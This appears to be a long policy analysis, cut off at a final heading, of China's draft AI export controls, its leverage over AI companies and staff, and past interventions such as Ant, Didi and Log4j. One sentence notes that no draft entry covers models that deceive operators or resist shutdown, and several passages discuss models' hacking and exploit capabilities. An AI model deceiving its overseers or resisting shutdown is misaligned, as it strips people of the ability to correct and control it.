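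The registration form is poorly suited to an open-weight release. Its main items are the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. A developer cannot name the recipients of a public download, and the value may be zero. None of these items concerns hacking tests or other evidence of danger, so an official who reads the form would learn that a release was coming but might not know that the model was dangerous.

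A MOFCOM spokesperson explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻 [CCTV News], 2026) that companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets no waiting period after registration, gives officials no express power to refuse and specifies no penalty for failing to register. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the announcement also treats all 40 technologies alike, so a company could export even one on the proposed prohibited list after registering, unless another law or a temporary ban stopped it.

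### Which models the draft would restrict

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Southern Window, sets out three thresholds from the annex to the announcement. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of them:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute, which is a one followed by 26 zeros
- at least two trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten models in the world

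A model can reach one of the first two thresholds without reaching the other. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore have to train on nearly 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, though it might have well over two trillion parameters in total.

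According to 荣, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten. The draft therefore covers the flagship models of several leading Chinese developers, except those that are already public.

The third threshold is awkward to apply before a release, because outsiders usually rank a model after trying it, and their rankings disagree. A company that offers hosted access first might find out only after people have used the model that it needs a licence. A company that published the weights on the first day could say that nobody had ranked the model yet.

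Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law, and restrict those trained on "important data". These entries have no size threshold. The draft also covers AI agents, such as those that can coordinate at least 60 others at once or choose among 200 outside tools, if they also meet certain performance targets. Agents above a set performance level would move to the prohibited list if they were mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

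Two entries in the draft concern hacking. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said that the listed technologies, including malicious-code generation, could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that they could threaten "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors or other malicious groups obtained them. This is an official, public safety reason for controlling at least one kind of AI. The entries on chip design and computing clusters look much more like an attempt to keep valuable technology from rivals.

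The draft's biomedical part would ban the export of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes. An official might try to extend this ban to a model that gives expert help with that technology, but a language model is not obviously microbial technology itself. The spokesperson also spoke of keeping AI under human control, but none of the publicly described AI entries includes a threshold for a model that deceives its operators or resists shutdown.

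The general thresholds measure size, computing power and rank, which are only loosely related to danger. A small model built to break into networks might meet none of the three, and officials would then have to rely on the two hacking entries.

### How the draft treats openness

MOFCOM would exempt hosted access entirely because the weights don't leave China. The ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, as quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

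Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would also be exempt. For new open-source releases, the ministry proposed an automatic licence, which a company would get more or less just by applying. The business outlet Caixin likewise reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that earlier open models are outside the controls and that future releases qualify for the licence.

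| What the company does with a restricted model | Since 16 October 2026 | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an app or API | No registration | No licence |
| Shares a model whose weights are already public | No registration | No licence |
| Publishes new weights | Registration, if this counts as licensing for use abroad | Automatic licence |
| Licenses a private copy to a foreign customer | Registration | Ordinary licence |
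| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Unclear, if ownership and control do not change | Automatic licence possible |

These rules are stricter on private transfers than on public ones. A company needs an ordinary licence to sell a foreign firm a copy of an unpublished model, but it qualifies for the automatic one if it posts the same weights for everyone. This makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to prevent deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, and 荣 links the draft to that case. If they were mainly worried about misuse, it would be strange to be stricter on private sales, since a private buyer can at least be identified.

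The spokesperson's test also leaves a possible gap. If a Chinese company trained a model in a data centre in Malaysia and published it from there, the finished weights would never have been in China, so publishing them would not take them out of the country. The company might have needed permission to send its code and engineers' designs to Malaysia, but the draft also offers the automatic licence to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad. Officials might have to use the Export Control Law to control such a release, since that law covers what Chinese companies supply to foreigners from any location.

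### A successor to Kimi K3

Suppose Moonshot AI finishes a three-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3 in the spring of 2027, and the final catalogue matches the draft. Moonshot would first check the model against the catalogue. The model would be restricted because it has more than two trillion parameters, regardless of its training compute or rank. If Moonshot had trained it on core data, it would be prohibited, and the company could not lawfully publish its weights.

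Moonshot then makes the model available through its own app and API. It needs no export licence for this, even if most of the users are in Europe or the United States. Within a few days, outsiders have probably tested the model's hacking skills and published some results.

Suppose a bank in Singapore asks Moonshot for a private copy of the model to run on its own servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, so Moonshot would need an ordinary licence for the bank's copy. The two reviews could take up to 45 working days. If the bank is not in a hurry, it may prefer to wait for the public release.

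To publish the weights, Moonshot applies for the automatic licence. The spokesperson described this as "basically" export upon declaration, but the ministry hasn't explained whether the company must wait for an answer or when an official may refuse the licence. If Moonshot gets the licence, it uploads the files to Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, including the bank, which doesn't need a licence of its own.

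The difficulty returns when Moonshot improves the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was Kimi K3 with further training and much stronger hacking skills. A company might claim that such an update was already in the public domain because the older weights were. Officials could reply that the new skill was not public, which seems right, since nobody could have downloaded it before. The published explanation doesn't settle how much a model must change before it counts as a new technology.

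At present, Moonshot would have to register instead of applying for a licence. An official who objected could ask the company to wait, but the announcement gives him no power to forbid the release. To block it, he would need a temporary ban under the Foreign Trade Law, a notice under the Export Control Law, or an informal instruction that the company chose to obey.

### Could a general model be a prohibited technology?

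The automatic licence would not help a developer whose model came under the prohibited entry on malicious code. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the drafting discussions, told 玉渊谭天 that companies will be able to apply to export restricted technologies but won't be able to export prohibited ones. If the malicious code entry covers general models that can hack, MOFCOM could stop a release outright by citing the model's hacking ability.

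The ministry's reasoning supports a broad reading. It wants to keep the technology from non-state actors and malicious groups, which could use a general model that writes effective malware as easily as a specialised one. The entry's name refers to what the technology does, whereas the draft prohibits agents only if they are "specifically or mainly" for sensitive uses. An official could argue that the ministry would have used similar words in this entry if it had wanted to exempt general-purpose technology.

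But a broad reading would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Almost any model that writes software well can write some malicious software. If that ability were enough to prohibit export, companies could export few of the models above the capability threshold, and the automatic licence for open-source AI would cover little. The spokesperson also described the scope of the controls as precise and limited. The drafters probably meant the entry to cover only systems or methods designed to produce malware and alter it to escape detection.

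Some models fall between these extremes. The draft would restrict technology that finds vulnerabilities and prohibit technology that generates malicious code, but a capable model often does both in a single task, finding a flaw and then writing a program that exploits it. A developer might call that program a test for defenders, but an attacker could use it unchanged. If a model did this reliably against real systems, an official could reasonably argue that the prohibition applies.

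Exporters classify their own technology, so the company would be the first to judge whether its model is covered. A developer with any doubt has good reason to ask the ministry, or to weaken the model's attack skills before release. Moonshot and Alibaba both weakened those skills in their autumn 2026 models. Moonshot must have planned to do so before the draft became public, but Alibaba had been discussing export controls with regulators since July at the latest, so it may have expected the prohibition.

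A Chinese court is unlikely to decide whether the prohibited entry covers a model, because a company told by MOFCOM that its model was covered would probably negotiate over what to remove. The vague wording therefore helps the ministry, which can leave ordinary releases alone and still have grounds to refuse an alarming one.

### The first registrations and what they show

On 22 October, six days after the duty began, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the models, but one may have been DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. If "1017" stands for 17 October, DeepSeek had at most about a day to register after the announcement.

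English-language reports made this sound more like a permit. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese sentence describes companies completing a procedure before a release, and the announcement requires only registration. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters, so the only source for the claim is one account with links to the state.

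If the claim is accurate, the registrations show that at least two leading developers thought the duty covered open-source releases or overseas licensing, and that complying did not delay them for long. They don't show that anyone in the ministry examined the models for hacking or weapons capabilities.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 too early to test the new rules, though the model is sometimes discussed alongside them. The model came out on 14 August and its weights followed two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. An American government centre found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber capability of any open-weight model it had evaluated, but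 was about four months behind the American frontier. Z.ai said the model's cyber skills had advanced faster than it expected late in training.

Regulators had been consulting Z.ai about export controls weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. They may not have known how capable the model was, or they may have known and accepted the risk. The draft would now treat the model as public technology, which it does not cover.

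Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it exceeds the draft's parameter threshold and Moonshot published the weights after registration became compulsory. Moonshot does not appear to have said whether it registered. If it did, officials had notice of a very large model with considerable hacking ability and let Moonshot release it on schedule. If it didn't, either the company thought the duty to register didn't cover open releases, or the duty is easy to ignore.

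### A formality or a gate

The evidence so far suggests that export approval will be close to a formality for most open releases. The ministry chose the automatic licence after months of talks with companies, and it has said more about what the rules do not cover than about what they do. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese analysts who said that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. If the ministry intended to block most releases, it would have had little reason to give these assurances, which companies and foreign governments can now cite against it.

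Even so, the ministry would gain a practical way to stop a particular release. A developer that has to apply must tell the state before it uploads, which no AI service rule requires. An official can then hold up the release by asking for more documents or not replying, without having to declare the model dangerous or defend a ban in public. 玉渊谭天 assured AI companies that they could carry on as usual, but in the same post it presented "targeted interception" of transfers that threaten national security as one of the system's purposes. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, likewise concluded that Beijing wants more oversight when the underlying technology goes abroad.

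Whether officials could stop a release in time depends on details that the ministry has not published. If the final rules let a company upload as soon as it has submitted the form, officials might have only hours to object. If the company must wait for a licence, officials could delay the release for as long as they withheld the licence, and a developer that had already announced a release date would have to miss it or break the law. The ministry would also need test results, or staff able to produce them, to pick out the applications worth delaying from the many routine ones.

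## What hold does Beijing have over AI staff and companies beyond these rules?

Officials might be able to delay a release by asking the developer privately, even if the release doesn't require a licence. The state has a good deal of leverage over the people it would ask. It restricts the foreign travel of leading AI staff and influences who may invest in their companies and which chips they buy. In 2026 it also forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that had already moved to Singapore.

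### Passports and permission to travel

The first reports of travel controls concerned DeepSeek and appeared in March 2025, two months after its reasoning model made it famous. According to NDTV, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially those in research and development. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind the policy, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that Chinese officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly because the officials feared they would leak sensitive information.

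Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval from the authorities before going abroad. The rule reportedly applied to founders, executives and researchers depending on how strategically important their work was, but Information Age noted that Bloomberg's unnamed sources did not say how widely it applied. Top engineers also had to hand their passports to their employers, on the grounds that they might have access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the line between company policy and government guidance as hard to draw.

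On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the controls now also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad (relayed by InternetUA, 2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already informed several specialists, and officials reportedly planned to lengthen the list. China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies (iNews24, 2026), but it had not treated private technology staff this way.

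The reports all rest on unnamed sources and don't identify the agency that approves the trips. Over eighteen months, three news organisations described similar controls, so the controls very probably exist, but the number of people they cover is much less certain.

The legal basis for restricting AI staff's travel abroad is patchy. China's state secrets law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. This would cover an engineer on a military project, but not one who knows only a company's commercial secrets. The 2012 exit and entry law also lets central government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they believe the person may endanger national security.

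A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 makes this second power more explicit. MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026) reports that officials can use it to bar citizens from leaving China over breaches of export controls or technology transfer rules that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters, reads Article 4 more broadly, as letting officials ban someone from leaving over a possible threat to national security even if the person has broken no particular export law.

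The regulation also covers conduct abroad. If a citizen breaks the law overseas in a way that harms national security, a central government department or the person's home province can bar them from leaving China again for six months to three years after they return (Mok 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). This provision would affect an engineer who published forbidden weights from Singapore only if he returned to China.

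These provisions allow officials to stop particular people, but they do not appear to require private companies' staff to ask permission for every trip. They apply even less clearly to an executive's teenage daughter. Immigration officials insisted in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that the regulation would not restrict normal travel. The approvals Bloomberg described therefore probably depend, at least in part, on private instructions that employers and employees choose not to contest.

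Travel controls help a government that wants to halt a release mainly by giving it leverage. A founder who receives a private instruction knows that officials can question him, keep him in the country and now refuse to let his family go on holiday. The controls also keep engineers from taking what they know to a foreign rival, which seems to be their main purpose. That knowledge is valuable to a rival even when the company gives its models away, because weights don't reveal everything about how the company prepared its data and ran the training.

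An engineer without a passport can still upload a model's weights. He may decide not to, because he and his family will still be in China, where the police can find him. But deterrence doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed that its model is dangerous, and officials can't learn what the model can do from an engineer's request to attend a conference in Paris. The controls may also backfire. Bloomberg suggested that they could lead ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. If those specialists founded a company abroad, Beijing would find it much harder to stop its releases.

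### Manus leaves for Singapore and comes back

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, edits files and writes code with little supervision. Butterfly Effect built it in Beijing and Wuhan and launched it in early 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in the company that April, and in July Butterfly Effect announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore.

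Manus's move to Singapore may have had as much to do with Washington as with Beijing. American rules largely barred investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment in Manus. According to *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026), a Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that the United States did not allow China to buy. Manus cut its workforce in China and concentrated on customers elsewhere.

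On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal reportedly worth about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On its face, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, and Chambers, a legal publisher, describes the deal as taking place outside China.

Chinese officials did not accept this. In January, MOFCOM said it would work with other agencies to assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they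 could not leave China. Three people described these events to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

On 27 April, the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement was one line long, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By then, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent had received their share of the money.

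The parties nevertheless undid the deal. In June, some of the original investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told its users that it would be independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the acquisition. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September it was operating under its original founders.

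Moving to Singapore failed to protect Manus because officials looked at where its technology, data and staff had come from, and gave little weight to where its parent company was registered. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order blocking the deal was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules. The sanctions he mentions for disobeying such an order include marks against a company's credit record, which would do little to deter Meta. The parties were probably under much more pressure because the founders could not leave China and the investors had other business there.

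Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary linked to state television, denied that the order went so far, arguing that AI companies could still go abroad and that this purchase was unusual. Chinese companies can still look for customers overseas, but a founder with Chinese citizenship, Chinese investors and technology developed in China should expect Beijing to claim a say in what happens to the company.

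The founders went to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. If they had stayed in Singapore, officials' leverage would have been limited to the investors, any staff and assets left in China, and Meta's wish to avoid a quarrel. If a developer had moved his family abroad, taken no Chinese money and decided never to return, Beijing might have little to threaten him with if he wanted to publish weights.

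Timing is the other reason for caution. The order came four months after the deal was announced, and Manus needed about four more to separate from Meta. The ordinary stages of a foreign investment review can take a total of 105 working days. Meta could still return the company by then, even if its engineers remembered what they had learned. To halt a release, Beijing would have to apply the same kind of pressure within days.

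### The summons of September 2026

Chinese regulators often begin by calling a company in for a talk, as they did with several AI developers in July 2026 over export limits. A less friendly summons came in September, after Anthropic published a report on the 10th accusing seven Chinese developers of relaying their customers' requests through its Claude models and collecting the answers. The CAC summoned all seven, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), which drew on The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

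Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. They feared that sensitive data from China's military, police and businesses had reached an American company, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), which relayed Western press reports. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet the CAC did not focus on it, which suggests that the regulator cared more about leaked data than about companies copying American models. Other AI companies began their own audits, according to *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026).

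News of the inquiry broke twelve days after Anthropic's report, so the CAC can evidently get its staff into a developer's offices quickly. It had imposed no penalty by 22 September. The inquiry does not seem to have interrupted either company's releases, since both had published new weights by early November. It would have given officials a pretext to hold back those models if they had wanted one.

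### Party committees, shares, chips and money

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party branch in any company with at least three Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for one. The branch has no legal right to run a private company, but it gives officials a permanent contact inside. Managers have reason to take it seriously. When regulators closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app in April 2018, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized and promised to strengthen Party work there.

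The state also owns shares in some of these companies. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a state-backed entity had taken 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board. A single director can't outvote the other two, but may hear about a planned release before the public does. Local governments invest on a larger scale, mainly to attract industry. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu (Z.ai) raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

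Officials can also influence which chips a developer buys. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This was presumably meant to help Chinese chipmakers, but officials could use the same power to make a disobedient developer wait for hardware. They are not publicly known to have done so over a release of weights.

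State contracts probably give Beijing less influence over open-weight developers than over companies that sell paid services to ministries and state enterprises. The Decoder reported that local governments had begun building DeepSeek's open models into their systems by March 2025. But anyone can use these models for free, so DeepSeek may earn little from these governments and would lose little if they stopped using them.

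Limits on foreign investment make developers more dependent on money from inside China. The government was already helping to decide who could invest in DeepSeek in 2025, according to the report NDTV relayed. Gordon cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had received warnings. The securities regulator was also getting stricter with Chinese companies that list through offshore parents, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

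The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were among the potential investors when DeepSeek began raising outside money for the first time that spring. Both have large businesses in China that regulators could disrupt. If officials wanted DeepSeek to hold back a model, they could approach such an investor as well as DeepSeek itself.

### Would a phone call be enough?

An official could probably stop a release by one of the best-known developers with a phone call, if the caller plainly speaks for the Party leadership, tells the company not to publish, and reaches it before the upload. The company's founder can't easily leave, its investors want to stay on good terms with regulators, and its chatbot needs the CAC's continued approval. People in the industry also remember what happened to Ant and Didi after they displeased regulators. Delaying one model would hurt the company far less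 than a long dispute with the government.

A call from a single ministry might be less effective, because ministries want different things. The CAC drafted the 2023 generative AI rules alone, but it issued a much milder final version jointly with six other agencies, including the planning authority. No official has publicly said who asked for the changes, but agencies responsible for economic growth had an obvious reason to want them. If the CAC asked Moonshot to hold back a model, Moonshot could look for a more sympathetic ministry to intervene.

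Local governments may resist a halt too. A city that has put money into Z.ai wants the company to grow and its models to be widely used, and city officials may never have thought about the risk of the models being used for weapons or hacking. They couldn't overrule Beijing, but they could argue for a release or be slow to pass on bad news about a company they had backed. These are guesses based on the officials' interests, since such disputes rarely become public. Even in the Manus case, where MOFCOM and the NDRC wanted much the same result, the decision took four months.

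Companies also test limits when they think they can get away with it. Manus completed its sale before the security review had cleared it. If Anthropic's account is correct, DeepSeek and Moonshot sent their users' data to an American company even though the CAC had regulated data exports for years. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, but Reuters reported in early September that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's products. The reported instruction to stop ordering another Nvidia chip came about two weeks later.

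In these cases, the companies faced a general rule or a mild hint, so they had some discretion. There is no public record of a Chinese developer publishing weights after an official directly told it not to. This is only weak evidence that developers obey such orders, because private instructions seldom become public and officials may not have given many. Still, a clear order would probably work where a hint would not. If an official phones to express concern about a model but does not say that the company must withhold the weights, the developer may run a few more safety tests and publish on schedule.

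Private pressure would be least reliable against a small laboratory with no chatbot, state investor or famous founder, because officials might not know whom to call until its model was online.

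## How has Beijing acted when other technologies or companies alarmed it?

There is no public record of Beijing halting an open-weight release, so the best evidence of how it might do so comes from other fields. In most of the well-known cases, officials acted within days of becoming alarmed, but several times they became alarmed only after the damage was done.

### Ant's cancelled share sale

Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Its initial public offering, at about $35 billion, would have been the world's largest, and the securities regulator had approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October. Three days later, Ant's controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, accused regulators in a speech of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops.

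On Monday 2 November, four financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. Officials also published draft rules that would make online lenders put up more of their own money. The concern behind the rules was real, because Ant arranged a vast number of consumer loans and left banks to carry most of the risk. Regulators warned that Ant would face the same kind of restrictions as banks, according to *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020).

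The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on Tuesday, on grounds that regulators had in effect created the day before. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the summons and the change in regulation, which Ant had reported to the exchange, and concluded that the company might no longer qualify to list.

Ant itself then called off the Hong Kong part of the IPO, and on 5 November it announced refunds for investors. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) described the refunds as a decision by the company and its underwriters, which the exchange "respects and supports". A developer privately instructed to withhold a model's weights might similarly announce this as its own decision.

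Ma's speech probably affected the timing. Anne Stevenson-Yang, an investment researcher quoted by Fortune (2020), thought regulators were telling Ma "what his place is". The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing. Regulators had known about Ant's lending for years and had approved the listing anyway, so a worrying technical report might not get such a quick response without a political offence.

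### Didi lists in New York

The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Reuters' sources said officials had urged it to wait while they reviewed how it handled data (Daily Sabah, 2022). Didi said it hadn't known before the listing that the CAC would open an investigation (TechNode, 2022). Both accounts could be true if the officials asked for a delay without saying what would happen if Didi went ahead.

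The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi on 2 July 2021 and had its app removed from Chinese app stores two days later. Seven government departments then sent inspectors to the company. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chairman and president one million yuan each.

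The CAC accused Didi of refusing to carry out regulators' clear requirements and of "feigning compliance" (statement translated in Webster, 2022, *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*). The CAC kept the details secret on national security grounds, so it isn't clear whether the requirements included postponing the New York listing. Still, Didi is the best-known example of a leading Chinese technology company that apparently went ahead against officials' wishes. It could do so because no Chinese authority had to approve the listing.

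On 10 July, eight days after announcing its review of Didi, the CAC proposed that any platform holding data on more than a million users be required to apply for a security review before listing abroad. The requirement took effect in February 2022. Uploading a model to an American site resembles Didi's listing in that a company can do it without a Chinese official's help. However, MOFCOM's export registration at least gives the state notice, and it came before any open-weight release had caused comparable alarm.

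### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children, which makes this the closest case to the irreversible release of a model's weights.

He Jiankui had entered his trial in a public Chinese registry on 8 November. MIT Technology Review found the documents and broke the story on the 25th, and no official is known to have reacted to the entry in the 17 days between. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, at first ran an article hailing the births as a milestone for Chinese gene editing, then deleted it as scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. The National Health Commission ordered an investigation on 26 November,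 and by the 29th the Ministry of Science and Technology had told He's team to stop.

Provincial investigators concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. Guidelines from 2003 had forbidden this use of embryos but carried no serious penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. China did not make implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right until March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

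The registry entry illustrates a weakness of export registration for AI, since registering a dangerous project with the state doesn't help unless someone who understands the entry reads it in time. The case also suggests that official pride in a Chinese achievement can disappear within a day or two, although He was one scientist with few powerful defenders.

### The right to know about software flaws first

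The details of a software flaw are a little like dangerous model weights, because anyone who has them can use them in an attack. The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued a rule on such flaws that took effect on 1 September 2021, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*.

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) describes China's rules on security flaws in network products. Companies that provide these products must report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. People who discover flaws must not publish them before a fix is available, and must not publish tools made specifically to exploit them. China had already stopped its researchers from entering hacking contests abroad in 2018.

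The best-known penalty came less than four months later. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs. The ministry first heard of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, according to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*. The flaw became public the same day.

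On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-intelligence partnership for six months. The ministry published no statement, according to South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear, because the two-day duty falls on a product's provider and Log4j was not Alibaba's product. Scott and colleagues say the ministry may have relied on the new rule or on a clause in the partnership contract.

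Alibaba Cloud had followed normal industry practice by telling the people best placed to fix the flaw, but its offence was not telling the ministry. Officials may want early knowledge of flaws for reasons besides defence, since Scott and colleagues also cite evidence linking Chinese agencies to the collection of flaws for use in hacking. An agency with that interest would want to examine a strong hacking model before anyone else had it, and might delay the model's release to do so without wanting to prevent the release altogether.

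The reporting rule covers flaws and doesn't mention models that can find them. If a company's new model discovers a hundred flaws in the company's own products, the company must report the flaws, but the rule doesn't require it to report the model. How much the rule has changed behaviour is also uncertain. Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in Chinese researchers' contributions to five large software suppliers and found a smaller and less consistent effect than they had expected.

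### Rare-earth licences

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which would also license AI exports, can tighten export licensing quickly. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals and of magnets containing them. Carmakers, wind-turbine makers and arms manufacturers depend on these materials, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

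By June the ministry had approved only about a quarter of the applications, according to an estimate in CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Ford had closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki had stopped making one of its cars. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, 74% less than a year earlier, according to Trivium China's *Export controls drive China’s REE magnet exports to five-year low* (2025).

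Beijing and Washington reached a deal in London on 11 June. Magnet exports that month were 157.5% higher than in May, according to Trivium China's *June REEcovery of magnet exports positive but far from whole picture* (2025). They reached nearly 3,200 tonnes, still about a third below the May 2024 level. The licensing rule stayed the same, so officials could ease the shortage by approving more applications.

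*China's rare-earth export restrictions* (Szczepański, 2025) reports that many exporters thought the ministry was being slow on purpose. If developers have to wait for a reply before publishing weights, the ministry could also use the proposed automatic licence for open-source AI to delay releases on purpose.

A second set of controls, announced on 9 October 2025, went much further. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese approval to export magnets containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar translated in Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, defended this as a reciprocal response to an American rule issued ten days earlier. Most of the measures were due to take effect on 8 November, but the ministry suspended them the day before, after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. It has since extended the suspension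 to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Both rounds were part of a trade dispute, and Beijing was willing to negotiate how strictly it applied them. It could likewise loosen a control on weights in exchange for American chips, even if the models remained just as dangerous. But the April licences have outlasted the truce. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, expects them to stay and finds that they did little to reduce magnet exports over 2025 as a whole.

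Export licensing also works better for magnets than for model weights. Customs officers can stop magnets at the port, and even a slow ministry can keep up the pressure because foreign factories need a new shipment every few weeks, whereas a developer needs to send its weights abroad only once.

### Warnings about OpenClaw

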